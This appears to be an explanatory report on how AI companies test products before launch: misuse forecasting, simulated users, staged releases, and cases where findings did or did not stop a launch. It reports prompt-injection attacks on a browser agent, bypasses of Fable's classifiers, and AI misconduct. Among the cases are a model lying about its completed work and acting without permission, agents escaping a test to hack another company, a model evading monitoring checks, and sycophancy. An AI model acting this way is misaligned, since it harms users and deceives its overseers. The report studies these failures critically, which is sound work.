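| 10,000 | −1.12 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | −0.72 | 13% (forecast) |

The sign error is also clear from the numbers. The formula as printed gives the worst of 1,000 requests an elicitation probability of 98%, but the company had just measured it at 1%. The error is probably only a misprint, since the published forecasts are reasonably accurate.

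In the main experiments, a language model wrote requests for dangerous information, and the researchers measured how likely several Claude models were to provide it. They used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability they would find among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but a forecast of 1% could still mean a true probability anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

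Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were that close. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% of those from a simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve. For a company deciding whether to launch, a forecast that is too high is usually less dangerous than one that is too low.

The combined risk from all requests matters as well as the risk from the worst one. If 100,000 requests each have an elicitation probability of 0.005%, at least one will almost certainly succeed, even though none looks dangerous by itself. The researchers can estimate this combined risk from the same line.

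Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute, but a real model could give away the same information in many different words. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers, at least 100 for each of 10,000 requests. Its predictions of whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases. Both the test requests and those in the imagined launch also came from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt.

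### Language models that play users

In replay, the conversation ends with the new model's answer. Some misuse takes longer to develop, as when a user gradually gets a chatbot to agree with their delusions. To test longer conversations cheaply, developers have a language model play the user. They give it a prompt with a goal, some facts and often a personality or rules of conduct. The simulated user then exchanges messages with the product until it reaches the goal or gives up, and software or another model grades the result.

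OpenAI tests its models this way in conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, using simulated users designed to be difficult. OpenAI reports that 99.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies on mental health complied with company policy, compared with 82.0% for GPT-5.5. On self-harm, the newer model did slightly worse, at 85.6% compared with 86.8%. These figures help compare models, but they do not estimate how often real conversations go wrong.

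Several studies have checked simulated users against people, mostly using τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents. The simulated customer might try to book a flight or return an order. The agent can look up and change records in a database, and software checks whether the database is correct at the end.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave the same 165 tasks to 451 people and to 31 language models playing customers. The agent serving them succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers tended to give order numbers and other details at once, while a person might write only that they needed help with a return. As a customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated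 customers also complained less when things went wrong.

More realistic instructions did not solve the problem. In a small experiment on 50 tasks, the researchers rewrote one model's prompt using what they had learned about real customers. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. One group of people compared with another scored 92.7 on the same index. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people did worse than the best general-purpose models.

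Participants' judgments of success also differed from the software's grades. Participants said the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the software marked as failures. A maker who relied on simulated customers and automatic grading could not detect this difference.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing only the model that played the customer, from Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, raised the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9% of tasks. A company could mistake a difference of that size for an improvement in its product.

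They also selected 18 tasks by how often the agent had succeeded with a simulated customer in five attempts. On the tasks where it had always failed, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. Part of this gap may be due to chance, since the agent could fail five times in a row on a task it can sometimes complete. Chance is less likely to explain the gap on tasks where the agent had succeeded with the simulated customer 60% of the time, but with only 39% of participants.

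The averages hid differences between groups. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of American participants who spoke Standard American English but only 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people over 55, the gap was almost 19 percentage points. Simulated customers were also a worse guide to how the agent would perform with AAVE speakers, so a company that tested only with simulated customers could unknowingly launch a product that served these speakers badly.

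The participants in both studies were doing assigned tasks, so they may have been more patient or less careful than real customers. The results still fit the British medical trial, in which simulated patients did not predict how real people would fail. Over-reliance is probably even harder to simulate, because a language model doesn't act tired or hurried unless prompted to.

Simulated users are still useful for finding crude faults and for comparing many versions of a product quickly. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people repeat a smaller set of the tasks, both easy and hard, to check whether the same version still performs best. This costs far less than testing everything with people, and companies that publish results from simulated users should do it routinely.

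### Old requests and new models

None of these methods can show what new things people will try. Replay tests a new model on requests that people wrote for an old one, and people stop asking for things that don't work. Suppose a company lets its chatbot send email. Its records contain many requests to draft a letter but hardly any to send one to 5,000 strangers, so a replay will find almost no spam. The company may then conclude that spam won't be a problem, much as OpenAI failed to foresee that spammers would use GPT-3.

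Old conversations were enough to reveal calculator hacking because the users were asking ordinary questions and the new behaviour came from the model. Replay helps much less when the new behaviour comes from the users. The WildChat results suggest that ordinary chat has changed slowly enough for conversations two or three years old to remain informative, but those conversations predict badly where models have gained tools. The forecasts are therefore likely to be weakest when a company needs them most, before it launches a product with major new abilities.

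The records are also incomplete. In the ChatGPT experiments, OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and someone planning a crime has an obvious reason to refuse. It also left out business customers, outside developers and any chat with an attached file.

A longer simulation does not remove the problem. Once the new model gives a different answer, the old user's next message no longer fits, and somebody has to invent a new one. A company can tell a simulated user to try sending spam only after someone has thought of spam. A language model could add thousands of other misuses to the written list, but the list would still not show which of them real people will try or how often.

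Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test requests from past use or from a small beta test, but they did not study changes in what people ask either. Only the beta test would include requests people make because the new model exists.

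## Releasing AI products in stages

A beta test is usually one step in a staged release. AI companies often begin with their own staff and then widen access. After each step, they can fix what went wrong or stop the release.

### What a company can hold back

A company can limit who uses the product, what the product can do, or how capable the model behind it is.

A company that limits who can use a product sees the complete product in use, but only by the people it let in. If it limits the product's functions instead, it can watch many more people use part of the product. When Anthropic first tested a browser agent, which clicks and types on websites for its user, it blocked financial sites. It could learn how people delegated their email, but not what they would do if the agent could reach their bank accounts.

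Companies limit what some people can do with a product by giving them a weaker model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Pro in ChatGPT*, free users get GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of three models, while most paying users get the flagship, Sol. The main reason is probably cost, but the effect resembles a safety limit. OpenAI can see what free users attempt, though not what they would achieve with Sol.

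The limits also fail in different ways. A list of approved people fails when somebody shares an account. A user may get a blocked function back with a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards. No wording can give a weaker model abilities it lacks, so this limit is the hardest to get around, but it gives honest users a worse product.

### From employees to everyone

Take the chatbot that can send email, whose maker found almost no spam when it replayed old conversations. It might release the email function like this:

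| Stage | Who is included | What the company can record | Misuse that can appear | What should stop the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Staff, including some who built it | Nearly everything | Over-reliance, such as approving drafts unread | The chatbot sends or deletes something without permission |
| Invited testers | Customers and experts whom the company picks | Sessions and interviews | Uses the designers never considered; attacks, if the company hires attackers | A tester defeats a safeguard against serious harm |
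| Waiting list or paying tier | Enthusiasts | Logs, automatic warnings, complaints | Careless habits that take weeks to form; the first spammers | Users check fewer drafts each week |
| Random percentage | A cross-section of existing users | The same logs, with other users for comparison | Common misunderstandings and ordinary fraud | Spam exceeds the comparison group's by more than an agreed limit |
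| Everyone | Also children, newcomers and organised criminals | Logs, complaints, news and police reports | Rare harms and tricks that spread online | No step remains, so the limit should trigger a shutdown of the function |

Employees are the easiest users to watch, but they are among the least like customers. Testing with them can still reveal faults in the product, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's unwanted actions in coding sessions. It is less likely to reveal deliberate misuse, because few people will try out a fraud on their employer's servers.

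Invited testers tend to know a lot about the technology. Android Authority's *Want Gemini features before everyone else?* reported that Google was looking for "power users" to test unreleased features of its Gemini app. They probably understand a chatbot's weaknesses better than most customers do, so testing with them will underestimate how often customers misunderstand it. Charging for access brings in a somewhat wider group, but it deters pranksters more than criminals, who can treat the fee as a business expense.

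The rarer the harm, the larger each stage must be. The company should write its stopping rules before a stage begins, because later there will be a launch date that many people want to keep. The rule for spam can be a maximum rate, but a single case of a chatbot deleting someone's mailbox should be enough to pause the release. The company should also wait if its monitoring broke down or hardly anyone used the risky function, because a lack of reports is then weak evidence that the product is safe.

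### Why a random sample tells more than volunteers

Suppose the email chatbot has ten million users, and the company that makes it gives the new function to a random 1% of them. Over the next month, the company suspends 300 of these 100,000 people for spam, or 0.3%, compared with 0.1% of everyone else. Because the users were chosen at random, the groups should otherwise be alike, so the function probably caused about 200 of the 300 suspensions. If the company released it to everyone, it could expect about 20,000 extra suspensions a month.

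Now suppose the company had asked for 100,000 volunteers and suspended 0.15% of them. It couldn't tell from this lower rate whether the function did little harm or the volunteers were unusually honest. If it would normally suspend only 0.05% of such people, the function tripled the rate.

The comparison works only if the company counts everyone it offered the function to, including people who never opened it. If it counts only those who tried it, it is studying volunteers again. Google (2026) allowed up to 15 days for a change to its Workspace office software to reach everyone. A gradual rollout like that also has to happen in random order to provide a comparison group, and a company may instead go region by region or customer by customer.

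A random sample of current users leaves out people who will join because of the new function, some of whom will be spammers. It also doesn't keep out determined attackers, since someone with 100 accounts has a 63% chance of getting at least one into a random 1% sample (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If a product could help someone attack a power grid, the company would do better to choose the first users itself, even though it will learn less about everyone else.

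### GPT-2 and the limit on strength

OpenAI made staged release well known in AI with GPT-2. The company feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam, so it published four versions over nine months of 2019, each with more parameters (the values a model learns in training) than the last.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
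| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Anyone could download each version. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers studied how dangerous the next version might be. A group at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's text, and the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. By this measure, doubling the model's size in the last step made little difference. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's output, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone.

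The company also watched for misuse. It found people discussing using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but it found no code, instructions or actual cases. This was one reason it published the full model.

This was weak evidence, because people ran GPT-2 on their own computers, where OpenAI could not see what they typed, although it later could with GPT-3. OpenAI could find misusers only if they talked about their misuse in places it was watching, so it would have missed a spammer who kept quiet.

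Publishing a model for download also makes each step irreversible, so OpenAI could not have taken back the August release even if it had cancelled the November one. It did not fully control the timetable either, because two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the largest model that August, three months before OpenAI released the original.

### A thousand people with a browser agent

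Anthropic had much more control over its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, because the model ran on the company's servers. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes the first stages. Employees used the agent to manage calendars, draft emails and file expense reports. In August 2025 Anthropic opened it to 1,000 subscribers to its expensive Max plan, who had to join a waiting list. The company wanted people who were comfortable letting Claude act for them and whose computers did nothing safety-critical. It advised them to avoid sites with financial, legal or medical information.

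The main danger was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email and the agent obeys them as if they came from its user. In one test, an email that seemed to come from the user's employer asked for old messages to be deleted, and Claude deleted the user's emails without checking. The attacker is an outsider, but over-reliance makes the attack easier because a user who has stopped watching the agent won't intervene.

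Anthropic tried 123 test cases based on 29 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. Anthropic ran the tests in a mode where Claude asks for permission less often, so users who left that mode off had more protection. The company said it wanted to get the rate "much closer to zero" before releasing the agent more widely, but it did not give a target figure.

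An attack success rate of one in nine is high for a product released to even 1,000 people. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) repeated that he expects the whole idea of such an extension is "fatally flawed", though he credited Anthropic for writing mostly about the risks. Anthropic defended the pilot by arguing that no internal test could reproduce the sites people visit, the requests they make or the attacks they encounter. That is a good reason for a pilot, and the restrictions kept the possible damage fairly small.

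Later that year, Anthropic opened the agent to everyone on the Max plan and published new results. Attack software that tried and combined many techniques had succeeded 7.6% to 11.1% of the time against the old safeguards, depending on the model, but succeeded only 1.4% to 2.4% of the time against the new ones. Most of the progress came from the safeguards, since even the oldest model improved from 10.7% to 2.0%. Anthropic warned that a 1% rate was still a meaningful risk. If each attack independently had a 1.4% chance of success, an agent that met 50 of them would have about an even chance of obeying at least one.

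These are all laboratory results. Anthropic did not report how many pilot users had encountered a real attack, or which of their requests to the agent Anthropic hadn't expected. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the pilot made the agent safer or whether a few more months of ordinary engineering would have done the same.

### Sora 2 and the people in the videos

The misuse of Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, was much easier to see, because users posted the videos they made. On 30 September 2025, the company launched an invitation-only iPhone app in the United States and Canada for making and sharing short videos. OpenAI did not let users upload photos of real people to animate, and a living person was supposed to appear only after recording their own face and voice and giving permission.

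Invitations did little to slow the app's spread. Each new user could invite several others, and people downloaded the app over a million times in under five days. Videos full of copyrighted cartoon characters appeared almost at once. OpenAI had relied on rights holders to object if they did not want their characters used. On 3 October its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them more detailed control, closer to the permission the app already required for living people's faces.

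Users also made degrading videos of the dead, whom the permission rule did not cover. In mid-October, OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request and said representatives of other historical figures could ask for the same. The actor Bryan Cranston found that the app had generated his face and voice without his consent, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after he went to his union.

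In Cranston's case, a safeguard failed, and a limited release is good at exposing such failures. But OpenAI's rules had allowed the cartoon characters and the videos of King. Someone from a film studio or King's family might have found that problem with a few days' thought, before anyone had the app.

The launch also shows that limiting who can use a product protects people outside the group only if the product's effects stay inside it. Anyone can copy a video to another site, so the videos hurt King's children regardless of whether they had been invited. A closed trial in which nobody could export a video would have revealed much of the same misuse with less harm.

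### The restricted releases of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access much more tightly. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. The company would first test new safeguards on a less dangerous model.

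Access to this model, its successors and two rivals then changed quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Anthropic starts adding about 150 organisations to the Mythos programme |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few partners |
| 12 June | The US government restricts both, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 returns for some American organisations; OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers |
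| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 21 August | Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code, without direct access to it |
| 30 September | Google withholds Gemini 4 Argon from the public |
| 6 October | Anthropic offers security teams three levels of access |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has strict classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check conversations and block dangerous requests about cybersecurity. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to release such abilities to everyone. It released Fable 5 a week later. The release is more consistent with that statement than it looks, because Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that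 were probably harmless instead of trying to separate attackers from defenders precisely. This broad blocking is easier to do well, but much more annoying for programmers.

### The US government steps in

The US government had little formal power over any of this. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that an executive order in early June had set up a voluntary framework for officials to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The details of the framework were unfinished.

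With Fable 5, the government used export controls instead, barring all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and gave no specifics. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all of them.

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that eight other models, some much weaker, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms in ordinary coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

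Anthropic was not alone in playing the report down, though it had an obvious interest in doing so. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risk beyond those that other public models pose. It is reasonable for a government to be able to stop a dangerous release, but if it doesn't say what is wrong, other companies can't learn what to test for.

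Two weeks later, OpenAI released a model first to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company did this at the government's request and did not want it to become the normal procedure. According to McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026), Altman told staff that officials were "approving access customer by customer". Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan objected that appointees were deciding who got the model with no law or oversight. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) called the resulting regulation ad hoc.

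Anthropic has since promised to give officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. This is better than a letter on a Friday afternoon, but it is still only one company's promise.

AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google was withholding Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being. Four weeks earlier, Google had opened a separate programme that gives governments and trusted partners its best tools for cyber defence (Flynn, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, 2026). According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks the background of organisations that apply. Organisations may give access only to their security teams and must track how those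 employees use it.

### What vetted experts can teach

The best argument for these releases is that they give defenders a head start, which has little to do with studying misuse. By June, Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company expected many rivals to have equally capable models within six to 12 months. But the flaws still have to be fixed, and Anthropic says that checking, reporting and repairing them has become the bottleneck. If repairs take longer than rivals need to catch up, many of the flaws will still be open to attack.

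Vetted experts are also good at finding where safeguards block legitimate work. Reviewing code for flaws looks much the same whether the reviewer means to fix them or exploit them. OpenAI said its preview was partly meant to test whether legitimate users could still do their normal work. When it released GPT-5.6 to everyone, OpenAI reported that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Users can retry blocked requests on a weaker model, and the company plans to reduce the burden on harmless users as it learns from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) adds that preview partners helped test and strengthen the safeguards, but it gives no count of wrongly blocked requests or of misuse during the preview.

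Experts behave very differently from the public, though. A security engineer at a bank uses the model for a defined job, under a contract, and knows her employer may be keeping records. She won't use it to run romance scams on lonely pensioners or come to depend on it for company. A preview with 20 such customers could go perfectly without revealing either problem.

Real attackers have even less reason to show themselves, since a criminal who gets into a restricted preview does best by behaving well until the model is public. Companies can pay experts to play the attacker, and OpenAI kept doing so during its preview. Before Fable's launch, Anthropic, outside companies and the American and British governments together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. None found a general way to unlock the model's dangerous abilities, but Amazon still found a narrow way past the safeguards.

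The clearest published case of misuse in these restricted releases was unauthorised access. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reported that a small group of outsiders reached Mythos Preview through a contractor on the day Anthropic announced it. They had not used it for cyberattacks, according to Fortune (2026). A list of 50 trusted organisations in effect includes all their employees and contractors, so the company has to watch for outsiders among them.

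Choosing who gets early access also creates a political problem. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that AI companies now help to decide which defenders get the strongest tools. Anthropic's second group of partners added more power, water and healthcare organisations, but most hospitals will never be selected, though they face the same attackers.

Limiting a product's functions can help. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes tools in which Mythos works in the background. The customer gets a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't ask the model for an attack. This seems the fairest way to share the benefits while direct access stays restricted, as it still is for Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos 5.2. But the company learns almost nothing about what those customers would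 have typed, so these tools can't replace a trial of the model itself.

### Does staging matter for small advances?

Some sceptics think staged release is mostly unnecessary because most new models are only slightly better than one the public already has. If last month's model did not cause a wave of fraud, this month's probably won't either, since millions of people have in effect already tested a similar model. A company that tests its models well, leaves a margin for error and monitors use after launch would gain little from staging, and its customers would get the model weeks later. These sceptics think staging is worthwhile only when a small advance could make a catastrophe possible, or when a model is far ahead of everything else, as Mythos Preview was.

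The Fable episode partly supports the sceptics. If eight other models could write the same exploit, withdrawing Fable for 18 days did not protect anyone from it.

But their argument depends on companies doing everything else well, and they don't yet. Even OpenAI's replays badly underestimated some of GPT-5.4's faults. A model can also be a small advance while the product built on it is a large one. Claude for Chrome's risks came from putting an existing kind of model where strangers could give it instructions. Sora 2's problems came at least as much from what the app let people make and share as from the quality of its pictures.

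Small advances also add up. If each of five releases makes a model 15% more useful to fraudsters, the fifth is about twice as useful to them as the original (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01), though no single step looks alarming. A company that releases in stages but compares each model only with the last one will approve all five. To detect the total increase, it would have to keep an older model and compare each new one with it.

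The length of a staged release should depend much more on what new things people can do with the product than on its version number or benchmark scores. A slightly cleverer chatbot with the same functions could go to a random 1% of users for a few days and then to everyone. If the chatbot gains the ability to spend users' money, the company should start with a few hundred people and a low spending limit, even if the model hasn't changed.

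## When test findings did and did not change a launch

A company can run all these tests and still launch the product unchanged. A finding affects the decision only if somebody notices it and tells a person with the authority to stop the launch. That person needs a threshold for how serious a problem must be to justify stopping, and the company must be able to accept a delay. Google's managers saw their drivers misbehave on video and gave up the design, whereas a Boeing test pilot's slow reaction in a simulator did not stop the 737 MAX.

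### Bing and the complaints from India

Microsoft told The Verge in February 2023 that it had begun testing Sydney, a chatbot in its Bing search engine, in India in late 2020. In November 2022, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot had become rude. The user wrote that it had told them that complaining was useless and that "no one will listen to you or believe you".

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft launched a new Bing with a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. Microsoft let people in from a waiting list, which more than a million joined within two days. Users soon published conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them. On 16 February, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose described a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that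 such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab".

Scott may have been right about the lab, but the trial in India had already produced hostile replies. The warning seems to have reached people who could have acted on it. In June 2024, the New York Times reported claims by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board shared by Microsoft and OpenAI. He said the board learned that Bing was behaving strangely but did not stop the wider launch. Microsoft at first denied using the model in India. It later confirmed that it had used the model in a small test there before the board's review, and said the board had approved the test afterwards.

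One angry forum post shows that a chatbot can be hostile, but not how often, and Microsoft had changed the model since its earliest tests. The complaint was therefore a weak reason to cancel the launch, but it justified paying 50 people to argue with the chatbot for an hour each. Microsoft said on 15 February that the trouble tended to arise in sessions of 15 or more questions. Testers who used the chatbot like a search engine would rarely have had sessions that long.

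On 17 February, Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges and each user to 50 exchanges a day. It said most people found their answer within five. It raised the conversation limit to six within days and to 30 by June.

### Google's reviewers and Bard

Google announced Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, on 6 February 2023, and opened it to people on a waiting list in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told staff that 80,000 of them had helped test it.

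Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that one of these testers had asked Bard how to land a plane and regularly got advice that would lead to a crash. Another said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February, a third tester had called Bard "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it, in a message that nearly 7,000 colleagues saw.

Members of the Google team that reviewed AI products for possible harm wrote in March that Bard was not ready, and Bloomberg reported that their director, Jen Gennai, overruled them. Gennai said that she had added risks to their list and sent it to senior executives, who decided on a limited, experimental launch with disclaimers.

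Google also required products to reach certain scores before release, but it was prepared to lower some of those thresholds. According to Bloomberg, Gennai told colleagues in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared, that a fairness score of 80 or 85% might be enough, instead of 99%. The requirement for child safety stayed at 100%.

The danger from Bard's errors depended on how often it made them and how often people would believe them. The employees' examples are anecdotes, and few pilots would ask a chatbot how to land. Google could have measured how often people believed the errors by showing a few hundred of them answers with planted mistakes about diving or medicine. Without such evidence, the reviewers could only say that Bard's answers were dangerous, and the executives could reply that a disclaimer would be enough.

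### GPT-4o's flattering update

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter people and agree with them too readily. The model praised bad business ideas and encouraged some users who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published on 2 May, explains the decision to launch.

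The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests and in A/B tests, in which a small random group of users gets the new version while others keep the old one. But some expert testers, whose job was to talk to new models before release, had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They complained about its tone but did not identify the problem as flattery. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company chose to believe the users' ratings, a decision it later said "was the wrong call".

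Users' ratings were poor evidence on this question because people like being flattered. OpenAI had trained the update partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which it thinks weakened other training that had kept flattery in check. So both the training and the A/B tests favored flattery. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that people who got the new version were also more likely to come back daily. A company worried about emotional dependence could see that as a warning, but most companies would see it as success on their dashboards. First-session ratings were also misleading in the month-long British trial of relationship-seeking chatbots.

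OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality, deception and reliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even without good numbers to prove them. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for flattery and let some users volunteer for an earlier trial. These changes address the right problem, but someone must still decide how much concern is enough to block a launch.

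### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for The Wall Street Journal that the model could complete difficult tasks without human help better than the company's earlier models. But researchers testing it inside the company found that it was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

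Both faults would make over-reliance more dangerous. A user who reads that the agent has backed up her files has little reason to check, and the agent may already have used an account she never meant it to use. The faults are also hard to separate from what makes the model useful. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

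OpenAI's evidence came from internal tests of the model, not from studies of users. The cancellation therefore shows that an AI company will sometimes stop a launch when its model misbehaves. It is not evidence that a company would stop one because of how users behave, for example if a third of testers approved the agent's work without reading it.

This time the people who noticed the problem could reach someone with authority. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, announced that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She did not specify the standard it had missed. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supported the decision to halt the rollout but said the published information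 did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper version, Sol. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model does what people want, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This resembles one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. It may well be much milder, and OpenAI disclosed it in a separate chapter of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). But OpenAI had not published its threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the original threshold or OpenAI changed it.

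Early testers of GPT-6.2 complained that the model got stuck in unproductive loops and ended tasks too soon. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports OpenAI's reply that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. This is a fair defence of the product, but it also means that some early testers had not tried the version that customers got, which is a weakness in the test. The FDA asks makers of medical devices to validate the final version to avoid this problem.

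### Which remedies work

A company with a worrying finding has more choices than launching or cancelling. The evidence for them is uneven:

| Remedy | Best evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Change the product | New safeguards cut attacks on Claude for Chrome's oldest model from 10.7% to 2.0% | A fix can fail: drivers made 31 errors with Volvo's old display and 33 with a clearer one |
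| Restrict functions | Bing's limit ended the long conversations in which most trouble arose | GPT-3's cap on text length hardly reduced violations |
| Warn users | An accuracy rating and a traffic light raised physicians' scores by 7.6 points | Drivers with classroom training still hit obstacles |
| Monitor users | OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days | Some users come to harm first |
| Delay | OpenAI added safeguards to GPT-6 Astra | Waiting achieves nothing by itself |
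| Cancel | Customers can't misuse a product they never get | They also lose its benefits, and the next version may share the fault |

Changing the product is the best-supported response to a test finding, provided the company tests it again. GPT-6 Astra shows why the second test matters. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test to see whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the product, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

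That is a large improvement, but later that month OpenAI cancelled the next Astra model, partly because it exceeded its permissions. A fix in one model evidently does not guarantee that its successor will behave the same way. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told the Science Media Centre that training a model to do better on the test that revealed a problem may leave the cause in place. He wants evidence that the improvement holds beyond that test.

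Restrictions work when they remove the conditions for the harm. Bing's hostile replies depended on long conversations, so limiting conversation length was sensible. Limiting the length of GPT-3's output would not stop spammers in the same way, because they did not need long texts. Even for Bing, the evidence that the limit worked is weaker than it could have been, because Microsoft imposed it on everyone and so had no comparison group.

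The physicians' traffic light worked better than most warnings because it appeared beside each answer and varied with the case. Bard's general disclaimer did not help users tell a good answer from a dangerous one.

Monitoring reveals a problem only when someone reads the results. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face hack a week after it happened, then paused new training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Monitoring users also won't catch everything an agent does on their behalf. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company therefore has software check GPT-6 Astra's behaviour whenever it uses tools for customers, which takes considerable computing power. OpenAI admits that Astra can sometimes evade such checks when testers instruct it to.

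Delaying or cancelling a launch is less useful than it sounds unless the company uses the time. Delaying the GPT-4o update by a month would have helped only if someone had spent part of that month testing it for flattery.

### Why the mistakes look obvious now

People who know how a story ended tend to think the ending was predictable. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 by giving people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and telling different groups that it had ended in different ways. Compared with people who were told no outcome, each group tended to judge the outcome it had heard as more likely.

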